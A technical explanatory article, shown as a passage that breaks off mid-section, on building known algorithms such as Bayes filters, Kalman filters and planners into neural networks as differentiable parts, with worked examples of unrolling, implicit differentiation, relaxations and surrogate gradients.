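# Algorithmic priors in end-to-end learning: known algorithms as differentiable parts of neural networks

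## What an algorithmic prior is

An algorithmic prior is an assumption about a problem that designers build into a neural network by fixing the steps of a known algorithm in its architecture. The network learns from data what the algorithm needs as input, such as how a robot's position changes when its wheels turn, or which camera images go with which places. Typical algorithms are Bayes filters, which track a hidden quantity through noisy measurements; value iteration, which finds the best action in every situation; and solvers for optimisation problems. Much of the work comes from robotics, which has decades of good algorithms and very little training data. Similar work exists in signal and image processing.

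In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability that someone assigns to a hypothesis before looking at the data. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, for any knowledge about a class of problems that is built into a learning method before training.

### Learning from data

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that computes an output from an input x, such as the pixels of an image, using adjustable numbers θ called parameters or weights. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Stacking many layers makes the function flexible enough for tasks that are too hard to program by hand.

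Training aims to reduce a loss, L(θ), a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss rises for a small increase in each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α is a small number such as 0.001, and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the error at the output back to the input. Every operation therefore needs a usable derivative, and ordinary program code often has none. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (Petersen, 2022) gives the conditional statement as the standard example. Its result is flat almost everywhere, so the derivative is zero, and where the result jumps the derivative does not exist.

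A network's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can represent as θ varies. Training searches that space for a function that fits the examples, but usually many functions fit them. Jonschkowski (2018), in *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, illustrates this with the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7. If the gaps grow by one each time, the next number is 11. If each number is the sum of the previous two plus one, it is 12. If each is the sum of the previous three, it is 13. The digits 1247 also occur in the decimal expansion of π, where the next digit is 6. All four rules fit the data perfectly, so the data alone cannot determine which is right. Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 shows more generally that, averaged over all possible learning problems, no learning method beats random guessing. A method can do better only by assuming something about the problems it will be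 used on.

A network that fits its training examples but fails on new ones has overfitted. This is a risk for large general-purpose networks when data are scarce. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019), a survey of networks that imitate iterative algorithms, reports that large general-purpose networks sometimes do worse than older hand-designed methods in medical imaging. Statisticians split the error on new data into bias and variance. Bias comes from wrong assumptions, and more data do not remove it. Variance comes from assuming too little, so that the learned function depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. Shrinking the hypothesis space lowers variance, and it raises bias only if it excludes the right functions.

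Jonschkowski demonstrates this with a classifier that separates two groups of points using two measurements, one of them irrelevant. After 100 examples, a classifier that ignores the irrelevant measurement from the start is much closer to the true boundary. This advantage has mostly disappeared after 1,000 examples, which suggests that prior knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

### From convolutions to algorithms

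The convolutional network, long the standard design for images, is the most familiar case of a prior inside an architecture. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so mapping a 100-by-100 image to another of the same size takes 100 million weights. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels and reuses the same weights at every position, so with a three-by-three neighbourhood it needs nine. The design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions hold well enough for photographs that the much smaller hypothesis space still contains good solutions.

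Convolutional networks trained end to end, with all learnable parts adjusted together to reduce the error of the final output, had beaten carefully engineered vision systems. In *Differentiable Particle Filters*, Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018) argued that this was possible only because the architecture suited images. Robotics had no comparable architecture, but it had algorithms. They reasoned that an algorithm that works across many robots and buildings must have captured something true about the structure of the task. They therefore proposed turning such algorithms into network architectures, keeping the steps and learning the models those steps use.

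Here, a "model" is the task knowledge that an algorithm takes as input. Suppose a robot in a maze has to work out where it is, using a camera and a sensor that measures its own movement. One image is seldom enough, because many corridors look alike. A Bayes filter therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible position. After each movement, it shifts and spreads the belief using a motion model, which gives the probability of each new position from each old one. After each camera image, it raises the probability of positions that match the image and lowers the rest, using a measurement model that scores how well an image and a position match. Repeating this loop is provably the optimal way to solve the problem if the robot's current position sums up everything in the past that matters for the future. Only the two models change from maze to maze, so Jonschkowski and colleagues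 kept the loop and replaced the models with small neural networks.

To be trained as part of a neural network, an algorithm must be differentiable, meaning that backpropagation can compute how a small change in its inputs or its model changes its output. This is often easier to achieve than one might expect. Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Integrating Algorithmic Planning and Deep Learning for Partially Observable Navigation*, point out that a weighted sum is already a convolutional layer and that taking a maximum is also a standard layer. In their networks, the weights are the parameters of the model, and the planning steps have nothing to learn. Training passes the gradient through those steps only to update the models.

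### Training for the task

Karkus, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning*, wrote down the general form. A policy π is a rule that turns what a robot has observed so far into an action. It results from applying an algorithm A to a model M with parameters θ:

π = A(M(θ))

The conventional way to choose θ is to make the model accurate, so that M(θ) assigns high probability to the recorded data. This objective does not include the algorithm. Karkus and colleagues instead choose θ to maximise J(A(M(θ))), where J scores performance on the final task, such as reaching a goal without collisions. Because this score depends on the algorithm, training adapts the model to the algorithm that will use it.

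Their smallest example shows how far the two objectives can diverge. A robot on a tiny grid has to reach an apple while avoiding two puddles. The safe route takes six moves, but the planner looks only four moves ahead, so it cannot find the route even with a perfectly accurate model of what each move does. When Karkus and colleagues trained the model through the planner, the model learned to predict, falsely, that a single move to the right would carry the robot two cells. With this model, the planner could find the safe route in four steps.

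The effect also appeared at a larger scale in the navigation work of 2018. In the easiest version of that task, a simulated robot had to reach goals in 200 buildings that were not in its training set. A planner with the true model of the environment and a complete map succeeded in 81.1% of trials. The same planning algorithm with a model learned end to end succeeded in 97.5%, although it had to work from camera images. However, the learned version was trained on demonstrations by the planner with the true model, and the researchers had removed the failed ones. When they left the failures in, it did no better than the planner with the true model.

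Models of this kind lose the reusability of an accurate motion model, which can serve any planner. A model that overstates every step suits only the planner it was trained with. Karkus and colleagues accept this loss where no better structure is available, which seems reasonable for a robot with one job but less so for a model that several systems share.

### Other ways to build the same robot

The robot in the maze could get its position from several other designs. The oldest is to write both models by hand. This works for laser rangefinders, since simple geometry gives the distance to a wall. For a camera, a hand-written measurement model would have to give the probability of every possible image from every position, including images full of furniture that isn't on the floor plan. *Particle Filter Networks with Application to Visual Localization* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2018) compares a filter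 with learned models against a standard filter with a hand-written laser model tuned to the simulated sensor. In simulated houses outside the training set, the filter with learned models gave better position estimates.

A second option keeps the filter but trains each model separately. One network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, another learns which images belong to which positions, and an engineer then puts both into the filter. Neither network's training accounts for how its errors will affect the filter.

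The unstructured network is at the far end and has no filter. It takes in images and movements and outputs a position, and it learns everything in between from data, including that movements shift a position estimate while images correct it. The usual choice at the time was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a general-purpose design for sequences that carries a list of numbers forward from step to step.

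Jonschkowski and colleagues compared the last two designs with their own, using 1,000 recorded journeys through simulated mazes with all objects and unique wall textures removed. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than the average step length. In the middle-sized maze, the filter with separately trained models was wrong about 11% of the time and the LSTM 6%. The same filter trained end to end was wrong about 3% of the time, and training the models separately and then end to end reduced this to 1.6%.

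With separately trained models, the filter did worse than a network with no algorithm built in. It did better only when training passed the error signal back through the filter. Part of its advantage also came from having the equations for how a movement changes a position. When it had to learn those as well, its error rose to 2.7%, still less than half that of the LSTM.

*How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (Kloss, Martius and Bohg, 2020) reviewed the earlier papers on three kinds of filter and also found the trainable filter ahead of the LSTM in each. The LSTM baseline is the weak point of these comparisons, because it shows only what one general-purpose network did with a modest amount of data and tuning. Karkus and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that a longer search over architectures and more data might have produced much better unstructured networks.

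### Penalties, symmetries and tools

A designer can also build knowledge into a network through the loss. In Jonschkowski's classifier, the designer knows that one measurement is irrelevant, and can either fix its weight at zero or add a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of that weight. The penalty leaves every function in the hypothesis space, and training will still settle on a non-zero weight if the fit to the data improves enough to outweigh the penalty. An algorithmic prior works like the fixed weight. No setting of θ turns a network with the structure of a Bayes filter into something other than a Bayes filter, so if the structure is wrong for the problem, the learned models can compensate only as far as the structure allows.

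A closely related method, which Petersen calls algorithmic supervision, puts a whole algorithm into the training objective. For example, a network might predict a three-dimensional shape, which a rendering algorithm then draws so that the loss can compare the drawing with a photograph. Gradients flow through the algorithm, as they do with an algorithmic prior, but the renderer is used only during training because the desired output is the shape. An algorithmic prior also runs every time someone uses the trained network.

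Weight sharing in a convolutional network imposes a symmetry by making each layer treat all positions alike. This restricts what the network can compute, but two convolutional networks of the same shape can still perform entirely different procedures. An algorithmic prior fixes the procedure itself. The two are easy to combine. For example, if a robot moves the same way everywhere, its filter can use one set of motion weights for the whole map, which adds a symmetry to the algorithm.

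Finally, a system can call an algorithm as an outside tool, as when a language model runs a calculator. The algorithm runs exactly, but usually no gradient passes back through it, so errors in its output do not directly train whatever prepared its input. Jonschkowski describes a similar gap in robot control, where engineers often learn a motion model first and then give it to a controller, so the choice of controller does not affect what the model learns. An algorithm can also serve only to produce training examples for a network that later works without it.

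### Origins

The idea of training an algorithm as a network goes back at least to Gregor and LeCun's *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010). Sparse coding describes a signal as a combination of a few building blocks, and the usual procedure refined its answer over many iterations, too slowly for real-time use. To speed it up, Gregor and LeCun turned a small fixed number of iterations into the layers of a network and trained the matrices inside them. One trained layer came as close to the right answer as 18 iterations of a fast conventional method, or 35 on a larger version of the problem. Monga and colleagues trace unrolling, the practice of turning each iteration into a layer, to this paper. Robotics researchers took up the idea in 2016. Jonschkowski and Brock built a trainable filter that stored its belief as a histogram, Haarnoja and colleagues did the same for the Kalman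 filter, whose belief is a bell curve, and Tamar and colleagues turned value iteration into a convolutional network. In 2017 Karkus, Hsu and Lee combined a filter and a planner in one network. A year later their group in Singapore and Jonschkowski's in Berlin independently published trainable particle filters, which represent the belief by a cloud of sample positions. These filters include a step that redraws the samples at random, which blocks the gradient. The Berlin group let the gradient stop there, and the Singapore group devised a smoother version of the step.

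## How gradients pass through an algorithm

Let θ now stand for the learned model that an algorithm receives, such as the cost of crossing each square of a map. The algorithm turns θ into an answer z, and a loss L scores the answer. By the chain rule, the gradient that training needs is a product:

dL/dθ = (dL/dz) · (dz/dθ)

The first factor comes from the loss and is usually easy to compute. The second is the derivative of the algorithm, and there are four main ways to compute it. Unrolling and implicit differentiation suit algorithms that refine a numerical answer over many iterations. Relaxation and surrogate gradients suit algorithms that make discrete choices, such as sorting a list or picking a route.

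### Unrolling

Many algorithms start from a guess z₀ and apply the same update again and again:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, θ)

Unrolling treats K of these updates as K network layers that share the same θ. Differentiating the update shows how the derivative changes from one iteration to the next:

dzₖ₊₁/dθ = (∂f/∂z) · (dzₖ/dθ) + ∂f/∂θ

The first term carries forward the effect θ had through earlier iterations, and the second adds θ's direct effect on the current one. When z and θ are lists of numbers, these derivatives are matrices called Jacobians.

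Starting from z = 0, the update f(z, θ) = θz + 1 with θ = 0.5 produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. This is the fixed point, the value that the update leaves unchanged. Solving z = θz + 1 gives z = 1/(1 − θ), whose derivative with respect to θ is 1/(1 − θ)², or exactly 4 at θ = 0.5. Differentiating through the unrolled steps gives 2 after three steps and about 3.96 after ten.

Three steps compute 1 + θ + θ², and the slope of that expression at 0.5 is exactly 2. Whether this is the right gradient for training depends on what the trained network will run. Gregor and LeCun wanted the best answer that a few layers could give, so they needed the gradient of those few layers. If engineers train with three iterations and later run the algorithm to convergence, the model will have adapted to a different algorithm from the one they use.

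Backpropagation works from the last iteration to the first and needs the intermediate values of each, so its memory use grows in proportion to K. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that this limits the number of iterations, although the algorithm needs enough of them to converge. Checkpointing partly solves this by storing only some intermediate values and recomputing the others during the backward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of K, according to *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

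The derivative can also get worse before it gets better. When the same example starts from 10 instead of zero, the iterates 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 move steadily towards 2, but the unrolled derivative is 10 after one step and 11 after two before it starts to fall towards 4. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand, 2022) analyses this effect for quadratic problems and finds a trade-off in step size. Large steps eventually converge quickly, but the derivative may first get worse for a long time. Small steps avoid this but converge more slowly.

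A more general explanation comes from Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*. Suppose each iteration shrinks the distance to the fixed point at least by a factor ρ, which is less than 1. Let e₀ be the initial distance and d₀ the initial error of the derivative. After k iterations, the derivative's error is at most

ρᵏ d₀ + k ρᵏ⁻¹ Γ e₀

where Γ depends mainly on how sharply the derivatives of f change with z. The second term contains the factor k, so it can grow before it shrinks. With ρ = 0.99 it grows for about 100 iterations. A poor starting guess makes it larger, and so does slow convergence.

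One remedy is to leave the early iterations out of the backward pass. Starting from 10, six steps give a derivative of 5.44 if backpropagation goes through all of them, and 4.25 if it goes through only the last three, which also halves the memory. This saves computing time as well, because differentiating an iteration takes three to four times as long as running it. In an example by Mehmood and colleagues, the time needed to run and differentiate 500 iterations is also enough to run 800 and differentiate the last 400. Another remedy is to start each solve from the previous answer, which keeps e₀ small.

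It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *PRDP* (2025), a paper on training through physics simulations, reports that the bad phase was practically irrelevant for its iterative linear solvers. Its explanation is that, with enough parameters, errors in some parts of the gradient hardly affect the whole.

### Implicit differentiation

The exact derivative of 4 came from an equation for the fixed point, without any iterations. Implicit differentiation does the same for algorithms whose answer has no explicit formula. Suppose the algorithm has converged to a z that satisfies

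z = f(z, θ)

If θ changes slightly, z must change so that the two sides still agree. Differentiating both sides gives

dz/dθ = (∂f/∂z) · (dz/dθ) + ∂f/∂θ

The unknown dz/dθ appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives

(I − ∂f/∂z) · (dz/dθ) = ∂f/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. In the example, ∂f/∂z is θ = 0.5 and ∂f/∂θ is z = 2, so the derivative is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4.

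The implicit function theorem guarantees that a solution z of the fixed-point equation z = f(z, θ) is a differentiable function of θ near that solution if f has continuous derivatives and the matrix I − ∂f/∂z is invertible there. The same reasoning covers minimisation, because the gradient of the objective is zero at a minimum and that condition can replace the fixed-point equation. Problems with constraints, such as quadratic programs, need further conditions.

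Training does not need the whole matrix dz/dθ. It is enough to solve one linear system for a vector u,

(I − ∂f/∂z)ᵀ u = dL/dz

and multiply u by ∂f/∂θ. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, built a general tool on this principle. The user writes down the condition that the answer satisfies, and the software derives the gradient. Any existing solver can find the answer, so nobody has to rewrite it in software that tracks derivatives, as unrolling requires.

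A real solver stops before it reaches the exact solution. Blondel and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the resulting error in the derivative is at most proportional to the error in the solution. The small example shows the advantage over unrolling:

| Iterations from zero | Value of z | Unrolled derivative | Implicit derivative at that z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.25 | 3.88 |
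| 10 | 1.998 | 3.96 | 3.996 |
| Exact | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Blondel and colleagues saw the same pattern in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, for which the exact derivative is known. For solutions of similar quality, unrolling gave a much larger error in the derivative than implicit differentiation. When they compressed a set of handwritten digit images into one synthetic image per digit, implicit differentiation was four times faster than unrolling with the same solver.

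With implicit differentiation, memory use does not grow with the number of iterations, because the backward pass uses only the final answer. In one test in *Time Without Timesteps* (2026), a paper on simulating coupled systems, implicit differentiation used 169 megabytes regardless of the number of iterations. Unrolling used less memory for very short runs, with 108 megabytes for 2 iterations, but it used 472 megabytes for 160.

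The paper also tested a ring of coupled oscillators where repeating the update no longer converges. Unrolling gave a derivative that was wrong by a factor of 83, while the implicit derivative agreed with a direct numerical check to within 0.04%. The update θz + 1 behaves similarly at θ = 1.1. Its fixed point is −10, but iterating from zero moves further away with every step. A different solver can find the fixed point, and the implicit formula then gives the correct derivative of 100.

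The method fails at θ = 1, because 1 − θ is zero and there is no fixed point. Close to such a case, the linear system is badly conditioned, so small errors in z cause large errors in the gradient, and an iterative solver needs many steps. The method also needs an algorithm that converges, which rules out filters and planners designed to run for a fixed number of steps.

A variant that takes less computation skips the linear system and backpropagates through a single update at the solution, which is equivalent to replacing I − ∂f/∂z with I. In the example, this gives 2 instead of 4, which has the right sign but half the correct size. Gradient descent can often still work with such an error. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) compared this one-step gradient with the full implicit one for removing noise from photographs, using models that contained an optimisation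 problem with a learned penalty for unnatural images.

Quality scores were about 28 to 29 decibels, and the two methods differed by at most 0.02 decibels on every model that the researchers trained both ways. The one-step version was consistently faster. Training took 2.7 hours instead of 26.9 for one model, and 13.3 instead of 41.2 for the largest. A third method, which starts with rough gradients and raises their accuracy only when training stalls, took about half as long as the others on the simplest model but was unstable or too computationally demanding on the larger ones. The comparison covered only smooth problems and did not include full unrolling.

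### Vanishing, exploding and chaotic gradients

The gradient through an unrolled algorithm contains a product of one Jacobian per iteration, and such long products tend to shrink or grow exponentially. After 100 steps, an effect that is multiplied by 0.5 at each step shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows about 14,000 times larger. For matrices, the corresponding factor is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue.

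A shrinking product is harmless in a solver that converges, because θ enters again at every iteration and only the influence of the starting guess fades. It is a problem when the loss depends on something that happened long ago, such as a robot seeing a landmark hundreds of steps earlier. It also makes very deep planners hard to train.

Gradient growth is worse when the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny changes in its starting point lead to very different outcomes. The gradient is then mathematically correct but useless for training. Metz and colleagues showed this by training the control network of a simulated four-legged robot with backpropagation through the physics simulator. The loss, averaged over random runs, looked smooth, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Backpropagation through 400 steps produced no useful behaviour, despite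 an extensive search over training settings.

Cutting the backward pass into shorter stretches worked only within a narrow range of lengths. With very short stretches the robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and with long ones it learned nothing. Cutting biases the gradient because it drops the effect of actions on much later events. Capping the gradient's size did not help at any setting. A standard reinforcement-learning method that does not differentiate the simulator easily beat all these attempts.

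Implicit differentiation avoids the long product of per-step derivatives, but it requires a fixed point, and a chaotic system does not settle into one. Designers of recurrent networks can instead change the repeated step itself. The LSTM, for example, has a structure that keeps each step's factor in the product near 1. Changing the step is harder with an algorithmic prior, because the algorithm determines much of it.

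### Relaxing discrete steps

Suppose an algorithm has to choose the cheaper of two routes, which cost 3 and 4. It chooses the first, and would still do so if that route's cost rose to 3.1. Like the conditional statement described earlier, the choice is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and training can't use it to adjust the costs.

A relaxation replaces the hard choice with a gradual one. The most common is the softmax, which gives each route i with cost cᵢ a weight

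pᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the choice is. At τ = 1, the cheaper route gets a weight of 0.73. The derivative of this weight with respect to the route's own cost is −p(1 − p)/τ, or about −0.20, so training can now adjust the cost.

Random sampling can also produce the softmax weights. We negate each route's cost, add an independent random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and take the route with the higher total. This picks the cheaper route with probability 0.73, its softmax weight. Each draw selects one route, but the average over many draws changes smoothly with the costs.

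Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, extended the idea to any algorithm that picks the best item from a finite set, including sorting and shortest-path search. If y(s) is the algorithm's answer for scores s, they replace it with the average answer under random noise Z of strength ε:

y_ε(s) = E[y(s + εZ)]

Here E stands for the average over draws of Z. When the noise follows a bell curve, the derivative is also an average:

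dy_ε/ds = E[y(s + εZ) Zᵀ] / ε

Each term requires only one run of the unmodified algorithm on noisy scores, so the method works even if the algorithm's inner workings are unknown. The method requires repeated runs, but these can be done in parallel. Berthet and colleagues found that a single draw per training example can be enough, because training averages over many examples.

All relaxations introduce a bias, because they give the gradient of a smoothed algorithm instead of the original. At τ = 1, the output is a mix of 73% of one route and 27% of the other, which no vehicle can drive. The smoothed minimum cost is 2.69, which is less than the cost of either route. An algorithm that takes a minimum at every step, as many planners do, would carry this error into the next step.

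Lowering the temperature reduces the bias, but the gradient soon shrinks almost to zero. At τ = 0.1, the lower-cost route has a weight of 0.99995 and the gradient is about 0.0005. At τ = 10, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48, so the output hardly depends on the costs. In an image-classification test, Berthet and colleagues found that accuracy fell at very high and very low temperatures, but a fairly wide range in between worked well. The same trade-off arises in the resampling step of particle filters.

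### Relaxing a whole program

Softmax and noisy inputs suit algorithms that choose the best of several options. Ordinary programs also contain conditions, loops and table look-ups. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations*, gave rules for relaxing each of these. They add noise from the logistic distribution to a variable each time the program reads it, and compute the average result by formula instead of by sampling. The statement "y if x < c, otherwise z" becomes

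σ(c − x) · y + (1 − σ(c − x)) · z, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−βt))

β controls the sharpness, like an inverse temperature. As x rises past c, the result changes gradually from y to z. If y gives a lower loss, gradient descent lowers x.

The output of a while loop becomes a weighted average of its outputs after each possible number of iterations, where each weight is the probability that the loop stops after that many iterations. In practice the sum ends when the remaining probability is negligible or at a preset limit. A look-up at position i in a table becomes a weighted average of the entries around i. A loop with a fixed number of iterations can be unrolled without relaxation.

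Tracking every combination of branches would take exponentially long, so the method averages each variable's value across the branches after each condition and continues with that average. The result can be very inaccurate when later steps depend on which branch the program took. Suppose a condition sets a to −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the next line sets b to 0 if a is negative and to a² otherwise. Following both branches separately gives an average of 2 for b. Averaging first makes a equal to 0, which makes b equal to 0.

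Petersen and colleagues follow nested conditions exactly and merge only conditions that come one after another. Computation then grows exponentially only with nesting depth, which was between 2 and 5 in their experiments, even where a program had hundreds or thousands of conditions in sequence. The method also draws new noise each time it reads a variable, which causes a different distortion. For example, x < x is always false, but it comes out as true with probability one half. Petersen and colleagues therefore advise relaxing only the variables that need a gradient.

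The general method beat specialised relaxations at learning from sorted examples and roughly matched them at learning from shortest paths and from silhouettes of objects. A fourth test, on the edit distance between strings, was new. These results are good because the method needs no new derivation for each algorithm.

### Surrogate gradients

Surrogate gradients keep the algorithm's output and change only the backward pass. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which runs the discrete step as usual and then backpropagates as if its output were equal to its input. This adds no computation, but the result is not in general the true gradient of any function, so following it is not guaranteed to reduce the loss.

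In the route example, suppose the algorithm chose the first route, written as (1, 0), but the training data show that the second was right. A suitable loss then has the gradient (1, −1) with respect to this choice, so reducing the loss means less of the first route and more of the second. Because the algorithm picks the route with the lowest cost, the straight-through gradient for the costs has the opposite sign, (−1, 1). Gradient descent moves against this gradient, raising the cost of the first route and lowering that of the second. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) uses this kind of identity rule, combined with a projection, for combinatorial solvers, which search a large but finite set of options for the best one.

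Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, derived a surrogate with a firmer basis. Their backward pass has three steps:

1. Add λ times the loss gradient to the costs, where λ is a positive number that the user chooses.
2. Run the solver again on the changed costs.
3. Subtract the new answer from the old one, divide by λ, and change the sign.

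With λ = 1, the costs in the example become 4 and 3, the solver switches to the second route, and the result is −[(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (−1, 1), which matches the straight-through gradient. With λ below 0.5, the solver still picks the first route and the gradient is zero.

Their main theorem shows that this is the exact gradient of a continuous function that fills in the jumps between the solver's flat regions. A larger λ spreads each jump over a wider range of costs, which makes useful gradients more common but the function less faithful to the original. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20 in their experiments. The procedure needs one extra call to the solver, which can be an existing program such as a commercial optimiser. It works only when the total cost is a sum of input costs, each multiplied by the matching entry of the answer, as in shortest-path and travelling salesman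 problems.

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, works for any step that makes a random choice y with probability p(y). If the probabilities depend on θ, the gradient of the average loss is

d/dθ E[L(y)] = E[L(y) · d log p(y)/dθ]

Nothing after the choice has to be differentiable, because the formula uses only the value of the loss. The estimate is unbiased for the randomised choice but noisy. If the loss in the route example is 1 for the second route and 0 for the first, the estimated gradient for the first route's cost is zero in 73% of draws and 0.73 in the other 27%. The average is the correct 0.20, but the standard deviation is about 0.32.

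This noise usually grows with the number of parameters, so gradients that use the algorithm's derivative are normally better when they are available. In chaotic systems, however, estimates based only on function values can be better. Metz and colleagues illustrated this with a smooth bowl overlaid with ripples. As the ripples became finer, gradients through the function became noisier without limit, while the estimates from function values stayed as accurate as before.

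Berthet and colleagues compared their perturbation method with the interpolation method of Vlastelica and colleagues and a plain squared loss on 21 label-ranking datasets. Their method did better or about as well on at least three-quarters of them. The comparison does not show the effect of the gradient estimator alone, because they paired the perturbation with a specially designed loss that is convex in the scores and whose gradient requires only the smoothed answer, not its derivative.

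### Software

General frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX unroll loops automatically when a program uses only differentiable operations. Blondel and colleagues released JAXopt for implicit differentiation. A programmer adds one line above an existing solver and supplies the condition that its answer satisfies. *Optimistix* (2024), another JAX library, uses implicit differentiation by default in all its solvers and offers checkpointed backpropagation through the iterations as an alternative.

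Tools for discrete steps are more specialised. Vlastelica and colleagues published the code for their interpolation method. Petersen released AlgoVision, which implements the general relaxation, and separate libraries for sorting, selecting the top few items of a list, and rendering.

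## Bayes filters as recurrent networks

A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, applies the same layer at every time step, and training determines what the numbers it carries forward stand for. A Bayes filter has the same form, but its numbers are the belief, and two fixed updates change them. Write s for the state, such as a robot's position, a for the action and o for what the sensors measure. The prediction step computes the belief before the new measurement arrives:

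b̄(sₜ) = Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · b(sₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all earlier states sₜ₋₁. When the state is continuous, an integral replaces it. The measurement update then multiplies this belief by the likelihood of the observation:

b(sₜ) = η · p(oₜ | sₜ) · b̄(sₜ)

Here η rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first formula contains the motion model, and the second contains the measurement model. Bayes filters differ mainly in how they store the belief. The simplest, the histogram filter, keeps a table with one probability for each cell.

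### A histogram filter by hand

Suppose a corridor has three cells and the robot is certainly in the first, so the belief is (1, 0, 0). The robot tries to move one cell to the right. In the motion model, the move succeeds with probability p = 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays put. After the prediction step, the belief is (0.2, 0.8, 0).

The measurement model now gives the camera image likelihoods of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the image matches the first cell much better than the other two. Multiplying the belief by these likelihoods gives (0.18, 0.08, 0), and dividing by the total of 0.26 gives a new belief of about (0.69, 0.31, 0).

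Suppose the training data show that the robot was really in cell 2. A natural loss is the negative logarithm of the belief in the true cell, here −log 0.31, or about 1.18. As a function of p, that belief is 0.1p/(0.9 − 0.8p), so the derivative of its logarithm is

1/p + 0.8/(0.9 − 0.8p) ≈ 1.25 + 3.08 ≈ 4.3

Because the derivative is positive, training raises p. At p = 0.9 the belief in cell 2 would be one half. The same backward pass gives a derivative of 6.9 for the likelihood of the image in cell 2 and −0.8 for its likelihood in cell 1. Training therefore corrects both models from one error, without anyone deciding in advance which model caused it.

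Errors also propagate back through time. Suppose the robot moves right again, and the next image gets likelihoods of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The belief in cell 3 is then about 0.75. It would have been higher if the first image had fitted cell 2 better, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to that earlier likelihood is about 2.3. A network that misjudged the first image can thus learn from an error one step later. The particle filter has trouble learning from later errors in this way.

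If moves work the same way in every cell, the prediction step is a convolution of the table with the weights (0.2, 0.8). The trainable histogram filter that Jonschkowski and Brock built in 2016 predicts this way. The filter's weakness is the size of its table. With 100 cells per dimension, a position on a floor plan takes 10,000 cells, a position and a heading take a million, and a state with five dimensions takes ten billion.

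### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter avoids the table by storing only the mean and the variance of a bell curve. In one dimension, let the predicted position be m̄ with variance P, and let a sensor report the position z with variance R. The measurement update is

K = P/(P + R), m = m̄ + K(z − m̄)

and the new variance is (1 − K)P. The number K, called the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If the prediction is 10 with variance 4 and the sensor reports 12 with variance 1, the gain is 0.8 and the new estimate is 11.6. With a poor sensor of variance 96, the gain drops to 0.04 and the estimate barely moves, to 10.08.

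In several dimensions, the variances become covariance matrices and the division becomes a matrix inverse. Every operation has a derivative, so backpropagation works without relaxation. The update is provably optimal only when the motion and measurement are linear and the noise is Gaussian. For other problems, the extended Kalman filter treats the motion model as linear around the current estimate, while the unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the model.

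The filter can't use a camera image directly, so in 2016 Haarnoja and colleagues put a network in front of it that turns each image into a measurement z and its uncertainty R. Kloss and colleagues later tested how much it matters to estimate R for each image by having filters track a red disc that other discs often hid. The extended Kalman filter learned a standard deviation of 0.9 for images where the disc was fully visible and 29.3 for images where it was completely hidden. When it had to use a single value for all images, it learned 25.4 and therefore relied mostly on its motion model, even when the disc was in plain view.

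In KalmanNet (2022), the motion and measurement equations are given, at least approximately, and a recurrent network learns to output the gain K directly. According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), the network consists of three small recurrent modules, whose memory can replace the covariances that the ordinary filter calculates. Training compares only the final state estimate with the true state, so it needs no correct values for the gain.

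This helps when the equations are slightly wrong, because the network can learn to rely more on the sensors, and nobody has to specify how large the noise is. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also learns the motion equations, keeping only the cycle of predicting and correcting. However, KalmanNet gives an estimate without a variance, which a planner would need to be careful when the estimate is poor.

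Several successors try to restore the variance. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports that its filter remained nearly as accurate as the optimal Kalman filter when the sensor noise differed from the training data, but its learned covariances did not always match its actual errors.

### Particle filters

A bell curve has one peak. A robot in a maze with many similar corridors may need to keep several distant positions in play, and a particle filter can do that. It represents the belief by n particles s₁, …, sₙ, each a guess at the whole state, with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Jonschkowski and colleagues turned its cycle into a network in three steps:

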